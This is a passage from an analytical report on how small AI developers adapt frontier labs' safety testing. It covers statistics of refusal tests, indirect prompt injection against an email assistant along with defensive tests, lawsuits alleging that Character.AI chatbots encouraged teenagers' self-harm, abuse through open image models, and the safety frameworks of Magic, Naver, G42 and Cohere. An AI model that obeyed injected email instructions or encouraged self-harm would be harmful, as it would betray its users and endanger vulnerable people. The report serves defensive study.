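Suppose the assistant would actually comply with a fraction *p* of requests like these, and that the 300 trials are independent. The chance that it refuses them all is (1 − *p*)^300. If *p* were 1%, that chance would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, the engineer sets the chance at 5% and solves for *p*:

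(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The startup can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the assistant complies with fewer than about 1% of requests of this kind. The rule of three, a shortcut that divides 3 by the number of trials, gives nearly the same answer. For all 520 AdvBench prompts, the limit would be 0.57%.

This is a real finding, and Kaur argues against dismissing such results as worthless. But the limit holds only if the trials are independent, and prompt sets often contain the same request in several wordings. If the 300 prompts were 30 requests in ten wordings each, and the assistant always treated the ten alike, the engineer would have only 30 independent trials, and the limit would be nearly 10%.

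The test could also miss rare failures. An assistant that complied with one such request in a thousand would still pass all 300 about 74% of the time. The 1% is an average over the set, but someone who wants a harmful answer can keep rewording the request until something works.

These issues matter less for the email assistant than the fact that all 300 requests came from a user typing into the product. The more likely attacker is a stranger who emails the business instructions meant for the assistant. Language models often fail to distinguish their user's instructions from text they are only supposed to read, so the assistant may do what the email says. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) reports that Microsoft's security response centre regards it as one of the most common techniques in real incidents.

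The stranger may want an action that looks ordinary, such as sending a document to a new address. Training a model to refuse requests about bombs or fraud doesn't help much here, because the assistant's job is to send documents. It could refuse all 300 harmful requests and still obey every hidden instruction it received. Kaur makes the general point that a clean result on one kind of input puts no limit on failures with another kind, unless there is some reason to think the two are correlated.

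The test also couldn't have revealed a leak between customers, because the engineer used a single account and there was no other customer's data to leak. One business's orders might turn up in another's replies if a programmer forgot a filter in the database search, or if the product reuses stored answers across accounts. In either case, the model would only be repeating what the software gave it.

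### Tests for the email assistant

The startup could run several tests that address these risks directly, using only made-up accounts and data:

- Set up two fictional businesses with distinctive records, then ask from each account for information that only the other one holds. Check the drafts, search results and stored answers for anything on the wrong side. A single match is a failure.
- Send the test accounts emails that contain harmless instructions, and count how often the assistant follows them. Include attachments and long threads if the product reads those.
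- Check that the business owner's own instructions still work. An assistant that ignored everybody would pass the previous test.
- Assume that an email has already fooled the model, and call the functions for sending, deleting and refunding directly. The surrounding software should still block what the assistant has no right to do, and ask the user before anything risky.
- Give the assistant a few hundred ordinary emails and look for replies to the wrong person, incorrect order details and promises that the business never made.

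Before the startup can say whether the assistant passed a test of the owner's instructions, it has to decide who may tell the assistant to do what. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), a study of hiring systems, notes that an instruction to waive a required qualification is an attack if it comes from an ordinary evaluator but a valid exception if it comes from an administrator.

The same arithmetic applies to the planted emails as to the harmful requests. If the assistant ignores the instructions in 300 independent test emails, the startup can put an upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate for similar emails, but attackers will write different ones. The fourth test is therefore probably the most valuable. If the database returns only the records that belong to the account asking, the model can't leak anyone else's records even when an email fools it. Microsoft similarly recommends keeping untrusted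 text separate, setting fixed restrictions on where data can go, and using more than one layer of defence.

This work requires someone who knows how the product stores its data and what the assistant can do, not a biologist. At an eight-person company, that person is probably whoever built the product.

### What companies report testing

There is little published evidence about the smallest companies, and the best survey of finished products covers mostly larger firms. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined public information on 30 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision. They included only agents that had wide public interest or whose developer was worth at least $1 billion or prominent in AI safety initiatives. They found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30. Only four had a system card about the agent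 itself, and all four came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Two of the products, from HubSpot and Perplexity, are similar enough to the email assistant to compare with it, although neither company is a small developer. HubSpot's Breeze lets businesses set up agents that work on their customer records. PacketLabs, a security firm, ran a penetration test on Breeze, and HubSpot added a protective layer around the model. HubSpot published neither the test's method nor its results, so a customer can't tell whether the testers tried hidden instructions or only examined the website and its logins.

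Perplexity's Comet is a web browser that can carry out tasks by itself. Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation of Comet and no independent testing. Perplexity had published research on defending against hidden instructions, the obvious risk for a product that reads web pages written by strangers. In 2025, outside security researchers still found several weaknesses of this kind in Comet, including that it could treat text on a web page as commands. Perplexity had worked on the right problem, but users had no test results showing how well the defence worked.

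DeepSeek, a mid-sized firm, is an example of the opposite mismatch. According to *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), the model card for DeepSeek-V3, the firm's general-purpose model, contained no safety evaluation. A public set of harmful requests would have suited that model well, since people can ask it about anything, and would have cost almost nothing to run.

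Companies may have run tests that they didn't report. They may keep results private for fear of helping attackers, and fewer than a quarter of the companies that Staufer and colleagues contacted responded.

### The case for shared tests

A developer with no safety staff can run a shared prompt set on the first day. It can catch an embarrassing failure, such as a fine-tuned model that no longer refuses harmful requests. A customer can reasonably expect any general chatbot to pass the test. If every developer uses the same prompts and scoring, buyers can compare products without trusting each company's own judgment of which questions are hard.

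A public prompt set such as AdvBench can distinguish a model that often complies with harmful requests from one that rarely does, but it can't rank two models that rarely comply, particularly when scores shift from one fine-tuning run to the next. Kaur calculates that to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between compliance rates of 1% and 0.5%, a tester would need about 3,700 prompts for each model, roughly seven times as many as AdvBench contains.

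Developers can also learn to pass a well-known test. A model may refuse a request in its published wording but comply when the same request is in the past tense or another language. A public set of prompts therefore works best as a minimum standard if someone keeps part of it secret and replaces the prompts from time to time. A startup can't do that for itself, but an industry body or a public institute could do it for everyone.

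Borrowed red-team tests are also limited in the harms they cover. Feffer and colleagues sorted 104 research papers on red-teaming by the risk they studied. Sixty-nine dealt only with content that people disagree about, such as hate speech or violent images, while 19 dealt only with harms that nearly everyone would call a failure, such as leaks of private information. A startup that takes its tests from this literature will probably get many questions about offensive content and few about its customers' data.

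Small developers shouldn't copy the way labs report results either. In nine public documents from frontier labs, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials. The email startup could do better in two sentences. The first could say that the assistant refused 300 of 300 requests from a named set, typed by a user, with one answer to each, and who or what judged the answers. The second could report what it found when it tested hidden instructions and leaks, or say that it hadn't tested them.

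Feffer and colleagues provide a list of questions for anyone planning a red-team exercise, which is more useful to copy than prompts. The list starts with what the testers are examining and which threat they have in mind, and later covers who will fix the problems they find. A small team could answer the relevant questions in a morning.

### Choosing a test

Security red teams were concerned with intruders. Frontier labs adapted the practice largely because millions of strangers could ask their models for dangerous help. A small developer with a general chatbot faces this risk too, and a public prompt set is a sensible first check. The risk is minor for the email assistant, as it was for the contract-search tool. Intruders are a much more relevant concern for the email assistant.

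Most small developers can run a prompt set, and those that host their product can also test accounts, permissions and logs. A developer who fine-tunes a model and uploads the weights can't test applications that other people haven't built yet, but can test the model and warn users that nobody has tested it inside a product that reads outside text or takes actions.

Uploaders also face the risk that someone will deliberately retrain their model to make it harmful. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, checked the reports for ten of the most-downloaded open-weight model families and found that only OpenAI's gpt-oss reported a test for this. Since even most large developers don't report such a test, it would be odd to expect one from someone working alone, unless their fine-tuning has added dangerous knowledge that the original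 model lacked.

A test built around attackers misses harm that can occur without an attacker. For example, an email assistant may promise a refund that the business doesn't offer. Tests made up of single messages also can't show how talking to a chatbot every night for months affects someone.

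## Companion chatbots and image generators

Frontier labs' catastrophic-risk documents are mostly about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, so a company that copies them for a companion chatbot or an image generator still has to work out its product's main dangers. An image generator can harm someone who has never used one, and a teenager can talk to a companion chatbot every night for months without asking for anything that a frontier lab trains its models to refuse.

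### Character.AI

Character.AI is unusually well documented for a companion product, mainly because many people have sued its maker, Character Technologies. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company in 2021 and opened the website to the public in September 2022. Users chat with "characters", including imitation celebrities, cartoon figures, romantic partners and self-described therapists. Anyone can make a character by writing a name, a description and some sample dialogue. The model predicts what the character would say next from the description and the conversation so far.

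In March 2023 the company had no revenue but was valued at more than a billion dollars, according to Dupré (2026), *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. It later had more than 20 million monthly users, according to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026). That makes it a mid-sized firm, though still tiny compared with Google.

Both founders of Character.AI had worked on LaMDA, a conversational model that Google decided not to release, citing safety concerns. When an interviewer asked about this in 2023, Shazeer said that large companies worried about "launching products that can say anything" and that a startup could move faster. Character.AI therefore began partly as a rejection of Google's caution. It still published safety policies, and by early 2024 they closely resembled those of other AI companies.

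### What the lawsuits allege

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, started using Character.AI in 2023. After he died by suicide, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024. According to her lawsuit, he became withdrawn within a month or two, had long romantic and sexual conversations with a character from *Game of Thrones*, and wrote in his journal that he couldn't go a day without it. On the night he died, he told the chatbot that he could "come home" to it, and it encouraged him. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), she told a Senate subcommittee that the chatbot never said it wasn't human and that the platform had no way to alert an adult.

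Juliana Peralta died by suicide in November 2023, at age 13. Her parents sued in September 2025, alleging that chatbot characters had drawn her into sexual conversations and that she had pulled away from family and friends. The Kentucky Attorney General cites a *60 Minutes* report that she mentioned her intention to kill herself 55 times and that the app never notified her parents.

Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, the first state suit over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The state blacked out many details until October. The full version describes 2025 chats in which characters urged one user to starve and encouraged another who was thinking of self-harm, according to Horwitz's *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (2026). Kentucky says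 that at least some of the users were children, but Horwitz notes that nobody has explained how these chats came about. Pennsylvania sued in May 2026 over a character that allegedly posed as a licensed doctor (Bloomberg Government, *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice*, 2026).

The two deaths, the company's published policies and the dates when it changed them are facts, but the claim that the chatbots caused the deaths is an allegation. Garcia settled with Character.AI and Google in January 2026, so no court decided the question in her case. It might have been hard to decide at trial, because a teenager may become unhappy from using a chatbot or may spend hours with one because he is already unhappy, and both can be true of the same person. Google says it played no role in developing Character.AI's products.

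In May 2025, before Garcia's case settled, Judge Anne Conway allowed much of it to proceed. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her conclusion that the app counts as a product where the claims concern defects in its design, but not where they concern ideas or expressions in it. She also said she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbots' output as protected speech "at this stage", according to a news report on Middle Tennessee State University's website. A judge must assume at that point that the plaintiff's account is true, so the ruling doesn't mean that the app was defective. But it drew attention to how the company had built the product, which can't be judged well by counting refusals.

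### Safeguards before and after the first lawsuit

| When | What the company did | Reported weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By early 2024 | Published a list of forbidden content | The lawsuits describe many conversations that would have broken it |
| October 2024, on the day Garcia sued | Announced a helpline message triggered by certain phrases, a notice after an hour's use, and changes to the model for minors | Researchers later clicked past the helpline message and kept chatting |
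| December 2024 | Limited minors to characters its staff had reviewed, and made the notice that characters aren't real people more prominent | "Therapist" characters stayed, with a stronger disclaimer |
| March 2025 | Offered parents a report on time spent and favourite characters | The report left out what was said, and a child could avoid it by changing an email address |
| October–November 2025 | Announced and began an end to open-ended chat for under-18s, with age checks | Researchers got in with a false age after the announcement |

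The Kentucky Attorney General lists these changes and argues that they were late and weak. Kentucky's examples from 2025 come after the first two rounds of changes. There is some evidence that later safeguards worked better. In *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, Oberoi (2026) tried to reproduce the behaviour described in Kentucky's filing and couldn't, though a reporter's short test can't rule out rare failures.

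The early policy restricted what messages could contain. The company later added measures that took into account who was using the product, for how long, and what they believed they were talking to. These measures fit the alleged harm much better, and most came after Garcia sued. Lawsuits and bad publicity seem to have done more than the original policy to make the company consider its own product, although it may already have been working on some of the changes.

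### Why single requests are the wrong test

Suppose a character gives a dangerous reply to one ordinary message in 10,000. A test of 300 messages would produce no dangerous replies 97% of the time. A user who sends 100 messages a day for three months sends about 9,000, which gives a 59% chance of at least one dangerous reply (1 − 0.9999^9000). These figures assume the replies are independent. In a real conversation, one bad reply probably makes another more likely, because each reply is based on the conversation so far.

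Harm can also build up even when every reply would pass the test. "I missed you today" is innocent in a story, but it may help to isolate a lonely person if a character says it every evening and sulks when the user goes out with friends. A filter that checks one message at a time would not block any of these messages. Role-play also gives ordinary words private meanings. The phrase "come home" does not mention suicide, but it might have alarmed someone who had read Sewell's earlier conversations.

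No one knows how often this happens. The best descriptions come from lawsuits, which involve the worst cases, and millions of people use companion chatbots without being involved in one. Some of them may well benefit. Shazeer, a founder of Character.AI, predicted that it would be very helpful to lonely or depressed people, but he was promoting his product, not reporting a research finding.

A copied self-harm test would also have been of some use at Character.AI. Advice to starve is flagrant enough that an ordinary set of prompts should catch it, provided that testers send the prompts to the characters as well as to the plain model, because a character's description can change how the same model answers. The company had more than 100 million characters by August 2025 and couldn't have tested them all, but it could have started with the most popular ones.

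A startup making a companion app could add longer tests in which a simulated user talks to one character over 60 pretend days, grows more dependent, and mentions self-harm indirectly. Testers would check whether the character discourages other friendships, claims to be human, or keeps playing its role when the user seems to be in danger. They should also check whether a helpline message appears before or after a harmful reply. Kentucky describes a journalist's test of a pro-anorexia character in which the warning appeared only after the harmful advice and didn't stop the conversation.

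Simulated users can't show how months of use affect a person, so the company would also need to check its logs. Without anyone reading the chats, it could count hours per day, late-night sessions and how often an account triggers the helpline message. One child mentioned suicide 55 times, which should have been easy to count.

Deciding what to do with the count is harder. A service might have a million users, 1,000 of them in danger, and a counter that catches 900 of those but also flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag 50,850 people, fewer than 2% of them in danger. The others may be writing sad stories or quoting a song. If the company notified a parent every time, it would expose the private conversations of many teenagers who were not in danger, and some might stop saying how they felt. Pausing the role-play and offering help does little harm when the alarm is false, so the company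 can take those steps much sooner.

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. Character.AI's own notice came after one hour. Because both reminders are timed for longer sessions, they do little for someone who uses the app for 50 minutes every night.

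### Setting the threat model beside the policy

A threat model for Character.AI could describe a lonely or troubled user, often a teenager, who spends hours a day with a character that is always available and nearly always affectionate. Over some weeks, the user sees less of other people and starts to treat the character as a partner or a therapist. The character may turn the conversation sexual, claim to be real or go along with talk of self-harm. The harm falls on the user and can happen without anyone intending it.

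The list of forbidden content from early 2024, as the Kentucky Attorney General quotes it, had 12 entries, including terrorism, hate speech, crime, buying illegal drugs and infringing intellectual property. Several others apply to the threat model, such as those on pornography, the sexual exploitation of minors and content that glorifies self-harm. But the list covers only content, not patterns such as isolation or dependence.

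The list also forbade "impersonation of any kind" on a site where people went to chat with imitation celebrities. Strict enforcement would have required the company to remove part of its main attraction. The mismatch suggests that someone wrote the text for a different service. It may have come from a social network's rules or a lab's usage policy, but nobody seems to have traced it.

A companion app can produce the dangerous content that labs designed usage policies and refusal tests to prevent, so both are worth having, particularly for self-harm. But neither covers harm that builds slowly, such as dependence. Character.AI had the means to go further, including accounts, chat logs, users' declared ages and the power to switch a feature off. A fine-tuner who uploads a role-play model has none of these and can do little about dependence beyond training the model not to encourage it.

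### The same gap at the frontier labs

Families and states now bring similar claims against the companies whose practices a small developer would copy. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes a growing number of wrongful-death claims against companies including OpenAI and Google over chatbots that allegedly encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm. Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports that eight state attorneys general announced separate lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, seeking financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards for ChatGPT.

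In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out that the eight states share lawyers and that their complaints contain large identical passages. The eight suits are therefore weaker evidence than eight independent investigations would be, and their claims are still allegations.

If these cases have any merit, a startup that had copied a frontier lab's tests perfectly would also have copied the gap in them. The Future of Life Institute grades nine companies on current harms using nine indicators. Four are scores on public benchmarks, and none mentions emotional dependence. In 2026 the institute added an indicator for how companies respond to harm that their systems cause or allegedly cause, which should at least record such cases. Labs have also begun to test for related problems, such as flattery, which OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 covered. A companion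 startup has good reason not to wait for the labs, because its whole product is long emotional conversation, which is only part of what they offer.

### What happens to the safeguards in a sale

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026), citing legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. Two days later, 40 attorneys general warned the court that the company's limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). The states wanted nine conditions on any sale, but the draft sale contract contained none of them (Rijo, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, 2026).

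In early December the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC to buy the app for more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney is to pay $20 million for a licence and certain legal claims. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part of the main deal at $24.7 million and the number of accounts at 21 million. Under-18s' accounts and data will not transfer, and the buyer promises to maintain safety standards, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The court still has to approve the sale and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

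A small company is more likely than a frontier lab to be sold or close, and its safety page may not bind the next owner. A buyer would find it harder to reverse the deletion of minors' accounts and data than to drop a promise about them.

### How open image models become tools for abuse

A single generated image can cause serious harm, usually to someone other than the user. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) concludes that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. People also use image models to make sexual pictures of classmates, former partners and celebrities without their consent.

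The process often involves several people who don't know each other. A company releases the weights of a general image model, perhaps with a filter for sexual pictures that anyone running the model at home can disable. Others fine-tune the model on sexual material and share the new version or a small add-on. Someone may then build a "nudification" app, which lets customers with no technical skill turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude.

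The original developer may not have intended any of this and usually can't see it. Bengio and colleagues report that companies and researchers have tried to make models unlearn harmful material, but that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse the unlearning. People who can fine-tune a model can often also undo attempts to remove a concept from it.

### What a copied text-model card leaves out

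A developer who fine-tunes an image model to produce realistic portraits might reuse the model card of a popular language model, which lists intended uses, training data, test scores, bias and a tendency to make things up. The entries on training data and bias are useful for a portrait generator too, but making things up is hardly a risk because the model is meant to produce invented images.

The main threat is that someone will take a real person's photograph from social media and use the model, perhaps with an add-on, to make a sexual image of them. The offender might be a stranger or a classmate. The person pictured may not find out until the image has spread, and deleting every copy is close to impossible. If the person is a child, the image is also illegal in many countries. The fine-tuner could describe all this in the risks section of the copied model card, but nothing in the borrowed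 text suggests these risks.

| Measure | Who can take it | Main weakness | What a copied text-model card has on it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering training data | Whoever trains the original model | Developers can't find everything in a huge dataset, and fine-tuning may restore what they removed | A heading for data, but no question about sexual images or children |
| Hosting rules | Websites that distribute models and add-ons | Copies survive on other sites and on people's computers | Nothing |
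| Provenance marks, which show that AI made an image | The developer or the app's operator | Simple editing can remove them | Nothing |
| Age and identity checks | The operator of a hosted service | They don't work on a downloaded model, and people can lie | Nothing |

Filtering removes some of the danger before anyone downloads the model. But an image model can combine things it learned separately, so deleting known abuse images may not be enough. The developer may have to exclude all sexual material. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering seems to work better against complex abilities, such as helping make a weapon, than against simple ones, such as producing offensive text. They don't give results for sexual images, but nudity seems closer to the simple kind.

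Provenance marks help investigators and news organisations more than victims. A fake nude clearly labelled as AI-made can still humiliate the person in it. Identity checks could do more if an app required proof that the person in a photograph had agreed to its use, but a small company would then have to collect sensitive documents, which it might leak. For most apps, it is simpler and safer to refuse to edit real people's photographs into sexual images.

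Copying a frontier lab's red-team exercise could get a small developer into legal trouble. In many countries it is a crime to make sexual images of children, and good intentions may not be a defence, so nobody should try to produce them as a test. A developer can instead test whether the model produces adult nudity, or adds it to a photograph of an invented adult, and get legal advice before going further.

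A fine-tuner can use a model card to warn people who download the model about its faults, but the people most at risk from a portrait model will probably never see the card. The fine-tuner can best protect them before uploading, by leaving out sexual training data or deciding not to release the model.

### The EU ban on nudification apps

The European Union has now banned AI nudification apps, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Lawmakers added it to the AI Act through the same amendment that postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028.

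The ban is coercive pressure in DiMaggio and Powell's terms, but unlike a customer's demand for a familiar safety document, it specifies the harm. A startup selling a photo editor in Europe has to consider whether its product can digitally undress people, which it could easily overlook while adapting a language model's model card.

The ban is only days old, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works. It should be easiest to enforce against an app with customers, payments and an app store listing. An anonymous person who uploads an add-on is harder to find, and someone who runs a modified model at home may leave no trace until the pictures appear.

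## Safety frameworks at Magic, Naver, G42 and Cohere

In 2024, governments asked AI companies to publish plans for dealing with catastrophic risks, and companies of very different sizes agreed to do so. The request was much more open-ended than the EU's nudification ban, which specifies exactly which harm companies must prevent.

Frontier safety frameworks mostly follow the same steps. A company picks a threat, such as someone with little training making a biological weapon. It sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model would give that person real help, and tests new models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company has to add safeguards and protect the weights better against theft, or hold the model back until it has done so. This approach suits a developer whose next model might do something no earlier model could, but most small developers will never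 train such a model.

### From one proposal to twenty companies

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the idea of safety frameworks to a 2023 proposal by METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic tried out the first framework that September, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their own.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments got 16 companies to promise safety frameworks. According to a UK government press release, the companies agreed that in the extreme case they would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't reduce enough. Four more companies signed later, and 12 of the 20 had published a framework by December 2025.

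The pledge was voluntary, and developers had been slow to keep an earlier one. Four had agreed to let the UK's AI safety institute test their models before release, but months later three had not yet given it access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

All three of DiMaggio and Powell's pressures probably influenced these companies. Governments asked for safety frameworks, though they couldn't punish companies for not writing them. METR spread a professional view of what a good framework contains, and it offers to help companies write one. Companies that were unsure what to write could also look at three famous examples. Nobody has worked out how much each pressure contributed.

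### What recurs

METR compared the 12 frameworks element by element.

| Element | Frameworks that include it | Magic | Naver | G42 | Cohere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Oversight of the framework | 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan for updating it | 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
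| Capability thresholds | 9 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Timing of tests | 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | No | No | Yes | No |

G42's framework has all nine elements in the table, Magic's has seven, Naver's five and Cohere's four. All four include safeguards, some form of oversight and a plan for updates, which are easy to promise in general terms. Fewer say when the company would stop development or deployment. The table records only whether an element appears, so a vague sentence counts as much as a detailed procedure.

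The threats are more alike than the procedures.

| Framework, December 2025 | Biological or chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | AI research, autonomy or loss of control | Other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | AI research | – |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | AI self-improvement | – |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | AI research, misalignment | Manipulation |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Autonomy, including AI research | – |
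| Amazon | Yes | Yes | AI research | – |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Loss of control | – |
| NVIDIA | Yes | Yes | – | Manipulation, discrimination at scale |
| Magic | Possibly | Yes | AI research, autonomous replication | – |
| Naver | As an example of misuse | Not named | Loss of control | – |
| G42 | Biological only | Yes | – | – |
| Cohere | – | Malware | – | Discrimination, insecure code, child sexual exploitation |

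Meta's newer *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* adds loss of control. Eleven of the 12 companies mention biological or chemical weapons, including companies that run a search portal, sell computer chips or write coding software. This agreement makes Cohere's list stand out, but it doesn't prove that anyone copied, because two companies with general chat models may well share that threat.

### Magic, Naver and G42

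Magic trains models to write software. TrustAtlas' *Procurement Pack*, a catalogue of AI vendors, lists it as having 51 to 200 employees and $465 million in funding. These figures are rough, but Magic is the closest of the four companies to a small developer, even if few startups have that much funding.

Magic's *AGI Readiness Policy* lists the threats of cyberoffence, automated AI research, autonomous replication (a model that copies itself to other computers and keeps itself running) and, potentially, help with biological weapons. Most of these are relevant to a coding model. Breaking into a system can involve writing software, and Sequoia Capital describes Magic's goal as automating AI research, so Magic's success might bring about one of the listed threats. Biological weapons are less relevant to a product meant for programmers, so "potentially" seems about right.

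Magic promised to develop detailed tests for these threats, with expert advice, before deploying frontier coding models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that Magic also uses benchmark scores as warning signs and that its board must approve any change to the set of benchmarks used. A company of this size can easily run benchmarks. A coding score probably gives some warning of a model's skill at hacking or AI research, but very little of its skill with pathogens.

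Naver is a large company. Eastern Mirror's *Naver unveils AI safety framework to respond to possible risks* (2024) calls it South Korea's biggest internet portal operator. Its first framework, from June 2024, covered misuse and what Naver called the "severe disempowerment of the human species", meaning that people lose control of AI. Naver would assess its most capable systems every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold. In a 2024 explanation, it suggested that the computing power used in training could indicate capability. For misuse, it would sort systems by use and need for safeguards, and delay deployment where a special use such as biochemical weapons required it.

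Human disempowerment is an odd first concern for Naver, whose AI helps people search and shop. The subject had some relevance because Naver trains its own large models, but the framework covered the model much as a frontier lab's would and covered the service around it in less depth.

Naver has since revised its framework. According to Edaily, version 2.0 extends it from individual models to services that may combine several of them, and considers context as well as performance. The revision reflects Naver's strategy of building AI into search, shopping, local services and content, as well as South Korea's new AI law. Naver now starts by classifying risks and assessing impact, and intends to apply its procedures throughout a service's life. A company may therefore start with a framework close to a frontier lab's and work out later what its own business needs.

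G42 is a technology group in the United Arab Emirates. Its framework has an initial list of two risks, biological threats and offensive hacking. A model reaches one of the biological thresholds if it could enable someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon. G42 also mentions biological design tools, specialised software that has little to do with most companies' chatbots, and acknowledges that there is less research on how to test them.

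On paper, G42 has the strongest procedures of the four companies. It promises an outside audit every year and internal reports at least every six months. Its governance board is made up of the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. A large group can fill those four posts, but the same board would take up half the staff of an eight-person startup.

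As of December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* showed updates for only four of the 12 frameworks, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Of the other eight companies, Naver and Meta have newer versions. Magic, G42 and Cohere had all promised to keep theirs up to date.

It is hard to tell whether the companies ran the tests they promised, because their frameworks seldom commit them to publishing results. Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on sharing test results with the public, governments and other interested parties. Magic and Naver got 0%, G42 25% and Cohere 50%. G42's six-monthly reports go to its own board and executives. Magic committed to testing every quarter, but not to sharing the results. Cohere says it publishes results on BOLD, a benchmark for bias in generated text, which fits the focus of its framework.

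### Cohere's own list of harms

Cohere is a mid-sized firm that sells language models to businesses and public bodies. It published its framework on 11 February 2025 and tied it to the Seoul pledge, but chose not to write the kind of document that most signatories did. Cohere said it was "not focused on speculative risks" and would deal with risks that are known, measured or observable (Cohere, 2025).

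The framework begins with what customers do with the models, such as analysing contracts or answering questions about company policy. It then rates four example harms by how likely and how severe they are in a business setting.

| Harm | Example | Likelihood | Severity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discriminatory outcome | The model summarises CVs for managers who are hiring | High | High |
| Insecure code | The model writes code for a company's own developers | Medium to high | Medium to high |
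| Malware | Someone asks for code to use in a cybercrime | Low | High to very high |
| Child sexual abuse material | Someone asks a writing assistant for such a story | Low | Very high |

The two most likely harms involve no bad intent. The contract-search startup had a similar threat model, since its customers were more at risk from mistakes than from criminals. Cohere also counts excessive refusal as a possible harm. For example, a model that refused to summarise non-English CVs more often than English ones would put some applicants at a disadvantage.

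Cohere says it sets catastrophic thresholds aside because studies of such risks often lack a clear account of how the harm would happen. It says research on biological weapons looks at access to information but neglects the later steps, and doesn't systematically compare language models with other sources such as the internet.

Whether or not these reasons are sound, they show that Cohere made a deliberate choice. It adapts the practice to its product, drops what it thinks doesn't apply and defends the omission in writing, so outsiders can dispute its reasoning. It also concedes that the same models would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot.

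### How well the argument holds up

Many of Cohere's customers run its models on their own premises or in a private cloud, where Cohere has no access to their data or computers. Cohere rates malware requests as unlikely because employers typically control how staff use internal tools, but it can't see whether employers do this in private deployments. The guess is still reasonable, because an employee who asks a company system for malware under their own name is taking a considerable risk.

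Private deployment is a bigger problem for discrimination, the harm at the top of the table, which Cohere considers most likely. Cohere's own example involves CVs stored in a customer's private cloud, where Cohere can't observe the harm. Its best chance to prevent it is before delivery, by testing whether the model summarises similar CVs differently and telling customers how to run the same test on their own data. BOLD measures bias in free writing, which is a different task from summarising CVs. Cohere also describes unpublished tests based on the harms it has identified, and these may be closer to that task.

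The argument is weakest for the several models, including Command R+, whose weights Cohere has released for anyone to download. A person running one at home has no workplace rules and nobody reading the logs, so the "low" rating for malware doesn't carry over. By its own reasoning about context, the framework should assess this case separately, but version 1.0 doesn't. The added risk might still be low if equally capable models were already free to download, but Cohere would have to make that comparison.

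Cohere's criticism of the research on biological weapons was partly justified in early 2025, but other developers were already doing part of what Cohere asked for. METR describes trials in which Anthropic measured how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices. OpenAI judged that one of its systems, before safeguards, was close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. These findings concern stronger models than Cohere's and don't show that Cohere's were dangerous, but they suggest that Cohere could have run an inexpensive set of biology questions on each new model and stated what score would make it reconsider. Stelling and colleagues similarly criticize Cohere's framework for not explaining what would change the decision.

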